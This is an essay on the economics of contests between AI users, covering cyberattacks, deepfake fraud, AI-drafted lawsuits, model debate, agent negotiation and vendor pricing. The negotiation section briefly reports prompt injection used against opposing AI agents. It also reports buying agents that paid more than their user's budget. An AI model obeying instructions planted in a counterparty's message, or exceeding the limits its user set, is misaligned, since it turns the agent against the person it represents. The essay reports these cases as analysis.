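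On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which described largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. (An executive order now requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Earlier that week CISA, the American agency for cyber defence, had said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). "Marked" and "numerous" are not measurements, and agencies that have just learned to recognise AI-assisted attacks may notice more of them. But three agencies in two countries reported the same thing within two weeks.

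The record patching and the rise in attacks are consistent if attackers are exploiting weaknesses other than those being patched. Software makers can remove a flaw in their code for everyone who installs the update. They can't remove a password that a company left in a public file years ago, and the company may not know it is there. AI makes such mistakes quick to find. Organisations vary widely in how well they maintain their systems, and in an earlier assessment the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between those that keep pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that don't.

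Attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders. *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again. But a hospital's agent could harm patients by shutting down the wrong computer, so somebody has to approve its actions, which takes time. Chismon, who works at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term for this reason. Bono similarly points out that companies that use AI to attack their own systems still have to fix each flaw they find without breaking anything.

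Defenders have one advantage at the moment because the automated attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that this may not last. Models are also improving, and by 1 December two had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

If AI keeps making flaws easier to find, fixing them one at a time may not be enough. David Weston of Microsoft argued in August that defenders can no longer count on critical flaws being rare, according to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026). He wants companies to remove whole classes of flaw, for example by writing programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, that would shrink the pool of flaws available to both sides.

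### Giving defenders a head start

The arms dealer in Vesperoni's model usually does best by selling to both sides at once. Some AI developers have instead supplied defenders first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted people and companies access to security abilities that it restricts for others. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) describes the company's part in both programmes and recommends testing by trusted defenders before a wider release.

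Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows roughly how much a head start helps the defender. If both sides get a tool at the same time and each finds 50 of a program's 100 flaws, the attacker ends up with 25 that the defender missed. If the defender has time to find 90 before the attacker gets the tool and finds 50, that number falls to 5. A head start helps less if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the attacker would then find few that the defender missed even if both got the tool at the same time.

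How long the head start lasts depends largely on open-weight models, because a developer can refuse to serve a suspicious customer but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In 2025 Epoch AI measured a lag of a year or less for models that run on a consumer graphics card. Restricting access can therefore protect against an attacker content with such a model for roughly a year at most. The NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Resellers undermine restrictions even when the best open models are far behind.

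Open models also help defenders who aren't on any list of approved users, such as a small charity's volunteer technician. The legal scholar Peter Swire has argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity leads people to fix them. An army, by contrast, gains nothing by publishing a map of its landmines. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses this contrast to ask when researchers should publish work that somebody could misuse. Publishing a model that finds software flaws seems more like publishing code than publishing a minefield map, but only where defenders can fix the flaws it finds.

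Having more capable AI doesn't always protect the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that tools built for defence can speed up attacks, and that the balance between attack and defence can shift unpredictably. Restricting who can use such tools limits this risk better than releasing them publicly, but it leaves the developer to decide who counts as a defender.

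### Forged receipts, voices and faces

In fraud, the attacker often has to convince a person, so appearance matters more. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, reported that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it saw in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. AppZen has a commercial interest in reporting such fraud, but image generators had improved enough that year to make the rise plausible.

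People are poor judges of cloned voices. In experiments that Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid published in 2025, listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Deepfake detectors do better in laboratory tests than on fakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested published detectors on fake videos, recordings and images that had circulated in 2024. On a common measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, their scores were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier tests. A 50% fall would take a detector from 0.96 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic specialists.

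When fakes are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from cloned voices, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both cloned and genuine voices. It catches 95 of the fakes but also flags 49,995 genuine customers, more than 500 for each fake it catches. The bank can't refuse all those customers, so it needs another way to check them.

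Checking something the fraudster doesn't control usually works better than judging whether an item looks genuine. In 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. Calling one of them back on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was. An employer can also check a receipt against a card statement. AI can make such checks cheaper.

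Banks already detect fraud on a large scale by examining the payment itself. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, lists detecting changing patterns of fraud among the defensive uses of AI. According to the trade body UK Finance, British banks lost £722 million in 2024 to unauthorised fraud, in which a thief uses somebody's card or account. They stopped another £1.45 billion, or about 67p of every £1 that thieves tried to take. Criminals took a further £451 million by persuading customers to send the money themselves, which is harder for a bank to spot because the customer made the payment. Total losses were almost the same as in 2023, so the spread of generative AI had not yet produced a visible surge in payment fraud.

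American losses have risen much faster. People reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's annual reports. The 2025 report was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI, which accounted for about $893 million, or 4% of the total. The true share may be much higher, since a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never find out. But even if such complaints accounted for no losses in 2024, most of the increase came from complaints that didn't mention AI.

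### What defence costs compared with what criminals take

As with spam, defenders often spend more than the criminals earn. Ross Anderson and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2012 and found that for older crimes that had moved online, such as card fraud, the costs of defence and disruption were roughly comparable to what criminals earned. For crimes that exist only because of computers, these costs might be ten times what criminals earned.

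In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern seven years later. Payment fraud and similar crimes cost a typical citizen tens of dollars a year, while purely digital crimes cost only tens of cents. Defending against the systems that supported both kinds also cost tens of dollars. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

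In more recent figures for payment fraud, spending on prevention and losses are still roughly comparable. Juniper Research, a market-research firm, estimated worldwide spending on fraud detection and prevention at about $21 billion in 2025. The *Nilson Report*, a trade publication, estimated worldwide losses to payment card fraud at about $34 billion in 2023.

Spending on computer security as a whole is much larger. The research firm Gartner forecast that organisations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on it in 2026. If Americans account for even a third of that, they spend about $235 a head, against reported losses of about $61 a head in 2025. The comparison is rough, because security spending also protects against spies and vandals, and it prevents crimes that would otherwise add to the losses. Most victims also never report the crime. The US Federal Trade Commission has estimated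 that Americans' true losses to fraud in 2023 could have been as high as $158 billion, many times what people reported to it.

Part of the $240 billion is profit for security vendors, so not all of it is dissipated. But unlike a hospital or an insurer, a thief has no rightful claim to the money at stake, so society would save nearly all of the real cost of defence if there were no attackers.

Better AI for defenders could also raise total spending. In an ordinary contest, spending is highest when the two sides are evenly matched. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a related result for two states that choose how heavily to arm. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight long wars. If attackers now have the advantage over poorly defended organisations, an AI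 tool that only narrows the gap may lead both sides to spend more.

Anderson and colleagues concluded in both studies that it would make sense to spend less on anticipating crime (through antivirus software, for example) and more on catching criminals. Evidence from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, gives this some support. British and American police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups, in February 2024. Ransomware payments fell by about 35% that year, to $814 million, according to Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis credited both police action and the growing number of victims who refused to pay.

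## When does a contest between two AIs produce something useful?

A bank and a thief trying to outspend each other produce nothing useful to anybody else, but a hospital and an insurer might if their arguments help an arbitrator work out who should pay. The simple contest formula leaves out the value of getting the decision right. Effort in the formula only changes how the parties divide the prize, so all the spending counts as waste.

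Suppose a hospital and an insurer spend $50,000 arguing over $100,000 of bills, and their arguments raise the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 90%. The spending is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more than about $167,000 of harm. Paying the wrong party only moves money from one side to the other, which is not in itself a loss to society. The harm comes later, if insurers learn that they can refuse valid claims or hospitals learn that they can pad their bills. A single dispute is unlikely to do that much harm, but a decision that affects thousands of later claims easily could.

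### Parties who can prove what they say

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies when a decision-maker can rely on information from people with a stake in the outcome, assuming those people can prove what they say.

Suppose a warehouse burns down and its owner has records showing exactly what the lost stock was worth. The judge knows only that the value was between nothing and $100,000. The owner can withhold the records but can't forge them. If the judge assumes the worst about anything the owner withholds, an owner who lost $100,000 will show the records. An owner who stays silent must then have lost less, so one who lost $90,000 also gains by showing them. The same reasoning applies to each smaller loss, so the judge learns the truth without hearing from an opponent.

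This works only if the judge knows that the records exist and what the owner wants. A less suspicious judge might accept a few carefully chosen invoices. But if the insurer has copies of the others, it will produce them, because they lower the award. When two parties want opposite things, any mistake the judge makes hurts one of them, and that party has a reason to correct it. Competition can make up for what the judge doesn't know, though Milgrom and Roberts add that it is not generally enough when the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed.

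The argument therefore holds only if the judge can check the claims with little effort and has time to consider them, and the two sides are about equally good at finding and presenting facts.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested something similar with language models in 2024. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. The models could quote from the story, and software checked that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from only one model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, and 60% without help. In later tests at Google DeepMind, debate helped most clearly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

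### Why pay an advocate for each side?

A court could instead have one neutral investigator look into both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this may work badly when the court can't see how hard the investigator searched and has to base the investigator's pay on the decision.

Suppose a search for evidence on one side costs 10 and succeeds half the time. The court rules for a side only if all the evidence favours it, and otherwise leaves things as they are. An investigator who earns a bonus for any ruling will stop after finding evidence for one side, because another search costs 10 and might prevent a ruling. An investigator who earns more when the court makes no ruling does best by not searching.

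Two advocates, each paid only if their own side wins, don't have this problem. An advocate who searches wins a quarter of the time, when they find evidence and the other doesn't, and never wins without searching, so a bonus of 40 is enough to cover the cost of the search. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to payments that depend on the evidence, and finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents.

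AI may weaken this case for advocates. A model has no bonus to protect, so a court could tell it to search both sides thoroughly. But the model may not be impartial. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers gave a ChatGPT model real police reports of minor offences and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos. It tended to recommend prosecution even when asked to take the defence's point of view. Such a model would be a poor neutral investigator and a poor defence lawyer.

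### Tullock's objection

Gordon Tullock, who introduced the contest formula, argued in 1980 that American and English trials push both parties to spend too much on lawyers. He preferred the courts of continental Europe, where the judge leads the inquiry. If each side's lawyer mainly offsets the other's, the parties would get the same result without either lawyer.

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) tested this on 814 wage disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two.

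| Who had a lawyer | Cases the employer won |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% |
| Union only | 19% |
| Employer only | 71% |
| Both sides | 45% |

The difference between 41% and 45% could be due to chance. A lawyer cost the union about $5,000 and the employer up to $15,000, but a permanent 1% raise was worth $2,000 to $3,000 for each officer, so hiring one paid off even in a small police department. This is the adoption trap with lawyers in place of AI. In 1978 both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases, and by 1995 each side had one in about 90%.

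Ashenfelter and colleagues found similar patterns in disputes over sacked workers, small claims and child custody. None of these studies assigned lawyers at random, and lawyers may turn down weak cases, which would make them look more effective than they are. But some randomised studies, including one of tenants, found that having a lawyer helps.

The table doesn't show whether the lawyers were a waste, because it records how often employers won but not how often they deserved to. Employers could win about 45% of cases with or without lawyers, even if lawyers helped arbitrators identify which cases employers deserved to win. Nobody can check this directly, since there is no independent record of the right pay rise.

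Tullock's argument also fits wage disputes. Both sides can look up what nearby towns pay, so lawyers have few hidden facts to uncover. The case for using advocates is stronger when evidence is hard to find, as in a lawsuit over a dangerous product.

Even then, parties can use the search for evidence to burden their opponents. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how software made digital documents easier to search, but lawyers demanded more of them and buried their opponents in irrelevant ones. One trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties hand over more than a thousand pages for each page that appears at trial. Large companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on digitisation's effect is limited and that costs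 might have risen anyway.

### Can courts check what AI writes?

By June 2025, courts had received at least 139 briefs with citations that AI had invented, more than 30 of them in May alone, according to Fortune (2025). Some came from prominent law firms. The number has risen a great deal since.

A clerk or a program can easily catch an invented case by looking it up, but checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer. Lawyers for mortgage companies said in National Mortgage News' *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026) that they were seeing long-debunked arguments as well as invented citations. Someone still has to answer these, which costs far more than generating them.

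### People who couldn't afford a lawyer

AI could make the most difference to people who had no advocate. In the Pittsburgh court claims that Ashenfelter and colleagues studied, plaintiffs without a lawyer got 24% of what they asked for when the defendant had one, compared with 65% when both sides had lawyers. A lawyer would usually take a third of that, leaving the plaintiff with 43%. A plaintiff whose AI was as good as a lawyer could keep almost all of the 65%.

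AI has so far helped people start lawsuits more than it has helped them win. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people representing themselves filed about 23,000 federal civil cases a year from 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' cases, and 41,490 in 2025. Their share of all cases rose from 11% to 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 by May 2026. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in cases such as civil rights complaints, where much of the work is explaining clearly what happened.

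In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that none of this proves AI caused the rise, since hard economic times also send people to court. But filings by people without lawyers rose nearly 80% this time, compared with only about 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included a severe recession. Shah and Levy also ran a detector on 200 complaints from each year, including those that lawyers wrote, and found AI text in 1% in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection.

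The new plaintiffs' cases seem about as strong as earlier ones. Among cases that ended within six months, dismissals rose only from about 60% to 63%, and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. If AI had mainly attracted people with hopeless cases, judges should now be dismissing a much larger share. Earlier cases were rarely strong, though, and people representing themselves still win a judgment less than 1% of the time.

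Quick settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. The settlements are the clearest sign of a gain for people without lawyers, but some may have come from weak claims, because a company that expects to spend $10,000 defending itself may pay $5,000 to end a worthless suit.

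Cohen-Sasson (*The New Pro Se*, 2026) looked for signs of AI in the wording of complaints by people without lawyers. Complaints that seemed AI-written cited more law, but judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. The complaints that seemed AI-written were also more likely to come from first-time plaintiffs, which is evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps habitual litigants. Cohen-Sasson didn't observe who used AI, so the gap in dismissals could reflect weaker cases, worse drafting or both.

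People who consult a chatbot instead of a lawyer may also lose confidentiality. According to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, a federal judge ruled in 2026 that a defendant's conversations with an AI system about his case were not confidential in the way conversations with a lawyer are.

The largest gains may go to defendants. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never reply, even though replying is not complicated and many of the suits lack merit. In these cases the court hears only one side, so an AI tool that drafts a reply adds information instead of cancelling the other side's argument. Such tools have not yet had a visible effect in federal courts, where the number of defendants representing themselves has fallen slightly since 2022.

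### Can judges keep up?

Shah and Levy counted the entries on court dockets, which record each motion, reply and order. In cases where a party had no lawyer, the average number of entries in the first six months rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in mid-2025. Where both parties had lawyers, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more cases, total entries from people representing themselves were 158% above their earlier average in each court.

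Cases take as long as before and end in much the same ways. This fits Tullock's view better than the idea that more argument leads to better decisions, although the mix of outcomes is weak evidence of whether individual decisions were right.

A plaintiff pays $405 to start a federal case and nothing for each motion after that. The opponent and the court have to read every filing, and everyone else waiting for the same judge waits longer. In October 2026 a judge on British Columbia's appeal court wrote that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings, BCCA justice warns*). The next month a Florida appeal court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing for himself in his own case after he flooded a court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court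 with AI filings, panel says*). Barring someone protects other people in the queue, but if that person later has a good argument, the court may never hear it.

Courts can also use AI to read. One early report suggests that it is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster, according to Curl and colleagues. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that depend only on documents, and a person reviews each award. American judges have been more cautious, partly because of mistakes. In October 2025 two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft faulty orders, which the judges had to withdraw.

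### AI lawyers for the prosecution

In *Will AI Lawyers Make Swords or Shields?*, O'Keefe (2025) first thought AI lawyers would be good for justice overall, then realised he had not considered how they would affect prosecutors.

Suppose the police refer 3,000 cases a year to a prosecutor's office that has staff for only 1,000. If AI halves the work per case for both prosecutors and public defenders, the office can bring 2,000 cases, with each defendant as well defended and each contest as balanced as before. Whether this is good depends on which cases the office used to drop. If they were serious crimes that nobody had time to pursue, the public gains. If they were trivial, the staff shortage was protecting people from prosecutions few voters would want.

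AI might also help defendants who plead guilty because they can't afford a trial. A cheaper defence would make their threat to go to trial more credible and could win them better plea terms.

### Would two AIs settle sooner?

Companies that sell legal AI often suggest that disputes will end sooner when both sides can predict the result. In the standard economic model of settlement, better prediction is only half of the effect.

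Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while the defendant puts that chance at 40%. A trial would cost each side $20,000. The plaintiff expects to net $50,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose $60,000, so both prefer any settlement between those figures. In general, they can settle if their estimates of the expected award differ by less than their combined trial costs.

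| | Gap in predictions | Combined trial costs | Possible settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000–60,000 |
| AI makes trials cheaper | $30,000 | $10,000 | None |
| AI also brings predictions closer (58% and 53%) | $5,000 | $10,000 | $53,000–58,000 |

Cheaper trials make settlement harder because the parties save less by avoiding trial. AI therefore helps them settle only if it improves their predictions of the outcome enough to offset this. If the parties instead spend the savings on more argument, as the simple contest model predicts, their trial costs stay the same and better predictions help them settle.

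AI can also change the terms of a settlement. Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, and only the defendant's trial costs fall, from $20,000 to $5,000. The middle of the settlement range drops from $50,000 to $42,500, although the merits of the claim are the same.

Better predictions could matter a great deal, because people are biased towards their own side. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident lawsuit. When the students knew which side they would represent before reading it, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Lawyers may have corrected this kind of bias in New Jersey. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with a lawyer offered pay rises about 0.6 percentage points higher, which brought the two sides closer. The effect disappeared after 1983.

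If both sides ask the same model for a neutral forecast, they should get similar answers. But a client who describes only the good parts of a case may get a flattering forecast. The federal data don't yet show cases ending sooner, and the small rise in the share that settle could have many causes.

### When AI agents bargain with each other

AI agents could also do the bargaining themselves, which would make it worthwhile to negotiate over small sums. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals, many for items that might otherwise have gone unsold. Such trades create value when the buyer wants the item more than the seller does.

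Anthropic also tested what happened when some employees had a stronger model than others. For the same item, the stronger model got about $2.70 more when selling and paid about $2.50 less when buying, with an average price of around $20. Employees with the weaker model didn't notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did. The price difference is a transfer between employees, so it would disappear if everyone switched to the stronger model, but people who can't tell they are losing are unlikely to switch.

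Shenzhe Zhu, Jiaxin Pei and colleagues found a similar advantage for stronger models in simulated purchases of electronics, cars and property (*The Automated but Risky Game*, 2025). Some buying agents also agreed to pay more than their user's budget, which harms the user even when the two agents are well matched.

A negotiating agent can also gain by deceiving the other side. In 2025, researchers at MIT ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Friendly agents did well on every measure, including the number of deals they reached, and domineering ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants instead used prompt injection, planting instructions in a message so that the other side's model would follow them. Like the fraudsters who forge payslips, they gained by exploiting a weakness in the reader, and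 the other side learned nothing true.

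## Do vendors gain from keeping a contest going?

A vendor that charges for usage earns part of whatever its customers spend on a contest. If a hospital and an insurer spend $25,000 each fighting over $100,000 of bills, and the vendor keeps 40 cents of each dollar after its costs, it earns $20,000. If the two had settled on the first day, it would have earned nothing. Economic models can show when a vendor would profit from making a contest longer or fiercer, but showing that any vendor has done so on purpose would take evidence of what its managers knew and intended.

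### Selling to strong applicants by helping weak ones

Vaccari models a vendor whose customers are job applicants who use AI to show how able they are. Each applicant is either strong or weak and knows which. The employer sees an applicant's letter but not how the applicant wrote it. The vendor designs the tool, then sets an access fee and a usage price.

We can add a vendor to the earlier hiring example, using invented figures for its tool. Employers pay strong applicants 100 and weak ones 60. Writing by hand takes effort worth 1 per unit of letter quality for a strong applicant and 4 for a weak one, so employers can tell them apart by a letter of quality 10. A single vendor then offers a writing tool whose computing costs 0.1 per unit. Applicants still have to edit the text, which takes effort worth 0.1 per unit for a strong applicant and 0.5 for a weak one.

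Suppose the vendor charges 0.9 per unit and no access fee. With editing, the tool costs a strong applicant 1 per unit, the same as writing by hand, and a weak applicant 1.4, compared with 4 by hand. Weak applicants could now copy a letter of quality 10 for 14 and gain 40 in pay, so strong applicants have to write a letter of quality 28.6, which would cost a weak applicant 40. A strong applicant can't avoid the extra expense by refusing to buy, because writing that letter by hand would also cost her 28.6.

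| Per strong applicant | Letter quality needed | She spends | Vendor's profit | Labour and computing used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One vendor, weak applicants edit at 0.5 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 22.9 | 5.7 |
| One vendor, weak applicants edit at 0.2 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 29.1 | 7.3 |
| Competing vendors, weak applicants edit at 0.2 | 133 | 26.7 | 0 | 26.7 |

In the second row, AI saves labour, but the vendor takes more than the whole saving. Vaccari calls this extracting the stronger senders' production savings. In the third row, the vendor improves the tool only for weak applicants, who still buy nothing. The vendor's profit rises by 6.2 per strong applicant because each strong applicant has to write an even better letter to stay ahead of the weak ones.

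A vendor that wanted to help struggling writers would make the same improvement, so the model is a reason to watch for this behaviour, but seeing it would not reveal the vendor's motive.

When two or more vendors sell the same tool, competition removes their profit, as in the earlier pricing example. The strong applicant does better than with a single vendor but much worse than with no AI, and the contest uses up more resources than in any other row. Vaccari also shows that the first vendor may keep the market to itself, because a second vendor that expects to earn nothing can't recover the cost of developing its tool. Several developers already sell good general-purpose models, so this risk is greater for specialised tools.

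### When improvement makes everybody but the vendor worse off

In another example, Vaccari considers two established vendors that sell the same tool and can each spend money to improve it. One vendor improves the tool for both strong and weak applicants, and the other keeps the old version. Employers can tell strong applicants from weak ones both before and after the improvement.

| | Existing tools | After the improvement |
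|---|---|---|
| Letter quality needed | 0.4583 | 0.5345 |
| Resources spent on signalling | 0.2639 | 0.2728 |
| Cost of the improvement | 0 | 0.0157 |
| Improving vendor's net profit | 0 | 0.0180 |

Total resource costs rise by 0.0246, and employers learn nothing new. Since the vendor gains 0.0180, applicants together must lose about 0.0427.

This comparison is against leaving the existing tools as they are. Signalling in the example still uses fewer resources than it would if everybody wrote by hand. Vaccari also proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common, and the model assumes that a better letter is useful only as a signal.

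Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, study workers whose early work both shows their ability and builds their skills. They assume many competing AI producers whose costs rise as they supply more, so the industry can make a profit even without a dominant firm. If the work has no value of its own, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from being able to buy it from AI producers, and most lose. Any gain to society then goes to the producers. If the work is useful and AI is cheap enough, everybody gains. A vendor selling essays to students may therefore profit at their expense, while one selling code to junior programmers may not.

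### Subscriptions that hide ability

A vendor can also profit by selling to weak applicants, and employers may then learn nothing from the letters. Suppose computing costs 0.8 per unit instead of 0.1. The tool now saves strong applicants very little, and a vendor could make only 3.6 from serving each of them.

Instead, the vendor charges an access fee of 19 and makes usage free. Weak applicants pay the fee and spend 1 on editing to produce a letter of quality 5. The total of 20 is what it would cost them to write the letter by hand. Strong applicants write a letter of the same quality by hand. Employers see identical letters, so they pay everyone the average, 80. Weak applicants net 60, as they did before AI, and strong applicants net 75 instead of 90. After paying 4 for computing, the vendor makes 15 from each subscriber.

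A strong applicant can't stand out by writing a slightly better letter. Each extra unit of quality costs her 1, but it costs a weak applicant who has paid the fee only 0.2. Extra quality becomes cheaper for her than for him only if she uses the tool herself and goes beyond a quality of 150. That would cost her 29 more than the ordinary letter and raise her pay by only 20.

In this example the vendor loses money on usage and recovers it through the fee. Vaccari finds similar cases in which free usage is the most profitable choice. Software companies sold unlimited subscriptions long before AI, mostly because customers like predictable bills, so the pricing alone is not evidence that a vendor wants to confuse employers.

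### More testing can leave employers knowing less

Employers can ask for evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari shows that a rule requiring more such evidence can backfire, because the vendor changes what it sells.

In one example, 95% of applicants are strong. With no work trial, the vendor sells to them, and their letters reveal who is strong. A rule then requires a trial long enough to provide 90% of the evidence needed to keep weak applicants from imitating strong ones. The letters now have to provide only the remaining 10%, which leaves the vendor little to sell to strong applicants, so it sells to weak ones instead. Both groups then send the same letter and do the same trial. The employer's average squared error rises from zero to 0.0475, the same as if it had given everyone the average rating.

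If the trial supplied all the evidence, nobody would buy the tool and the employer could again tell everybody apart. An employer that foresaw the vendor's response also wouldn't choose the longer trial. The result is a reason for caution about outside rules that require a moderate amount of testing.

Even when more testing helps, the vendor's response can reduce the benefit. In Vaccari's example, some weak applicants send the same letter as strong ones and the rest don't try. As the trial gets longer, the vendor makes the shared letter easier to produce, so more weak applicants send it. If the trial provides half of the evidence needed, a small increase in its length improves accuracy by about 30% less than if the vendor did not react.

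### Why a vendor may prefer balanced rivals

A vendor can also profit from helping the weaker side in an ordinary contest over a fixed prize. In the earlier example, one contestant paid four times as much as its rival for each unit of effort, and equalizing their costs raised total spending from 32 to 50. The profit of a vendor with a 40% margin on that spending would rise from 12.8 to 20, while the contestants' combined net gain would fall from 68 to 50.

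Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2013), in *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants*, study how an organiser should set the rules to get the most total effort. The organiser can give some contestants' effort extra weight. They find that the organiser should favour weak contestants enough to draw some of them in, but should not give everyone an equal chance of winning unless the contestants are identical.

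Their earlier working paper, *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (2009), attributes this to the discouragement effect in lopsided contests. But favouring very weak contestants too much also discourages the strong. Suppose two contestants would gain 100 by winning and a third would gain 25, and effort costs each of them 1 per unit. Without help, the third stays out and the others make 50 units of effort between them. The formula in the working paper implies that the best handicap gives the third a one-in-six chance of winning and raises total effort to about 52. A vendor would gain little from bringing in such a weak rival. The gain from levelling is much larger when there are only two sides, because the best handicap then gives each an even chance.

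Most AI vendors can't set the rules of a contest, but they can decide whom to train, which tasks to improve and what to charge each side. A hiring platform can make those decisions and also set the rules.

Real contestants may also respond less to unequal strength than the theory predicts. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) found that stronger contestants did not ease off against weak opponents as predicted, perhaps because they didn't expect those opponents to give up. If contestants behave this way, unequal contests already involve more spending than the formula implies, and levelling them would bring a vendor less extra business.

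### When a model provider's customers compete on quality

The contest can also be between companies that build products on the same AI model. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both adapted OpenAI's models to make assistants for lawyers. In their economic model, two firms pay a provider to train its AI model further on their own data, which improves their products, and pay again each time a customer uses the product.

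When customers care more about which product is better, each firm buys more training to get ahead. This always raises the provider's profit and lowers the firms' profits. I solved the model for one case, with price competition and both cost settings equal to 1. Raising the strength of quality competition from 0 to 1 increases the provider's profit by about 10% and reduces each firm's by about 15%. Consumers gain about 20% because both products improve.

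This is closer to a research race than to a billing dispute. The firms' efforts to overtake each other cancel out, but the better products remain. A provider that encouraged this rivalry, for example by publishing rankings of its customers' products, would profit from it and might still leave society better off.

More price competition among a model provider's customers has less predictable effects on the provider. It lowers the price of the final product, which increases usage, but it also gives these firms less reason to pay for training. The provider loses overall if quality competition was already strong.

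### The precedent of click fraud

Search engines faced a similar conflict of interest twenty years ago. They charge advertisers for each click on an ad. Website owners who display the ads can click on them to raise their own income, and a business can click on a rival's ads to use up the rival's budget. The search engine gets paid for these false clicks too, unless it catches them.

In *Click Fraud* (2009), Wilbur and Zhu found that click fraud does not change a search engine's revenue if advertisers know how much of it there is. Suppose 100 genuine clicks are worth $1 each to an advertiser. If a fifth of all clicks are false, the advertiser gets 125 clicks for every 100 genuine ones, bids 80 cents instead of $1 and still pays $100.

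When advertisers don't know how much click fraud to expect, whether the search engine gains from it depends on how close the auction is. In a close auction, the winner makes little profit from each click and limits its budget in case fraud is high, so the search engine loses revenue. An advertiser with a large lead over its rivals earns too much from the ad to risk losing its place, so it pays for the false clicks and the search engine gains at its expense.

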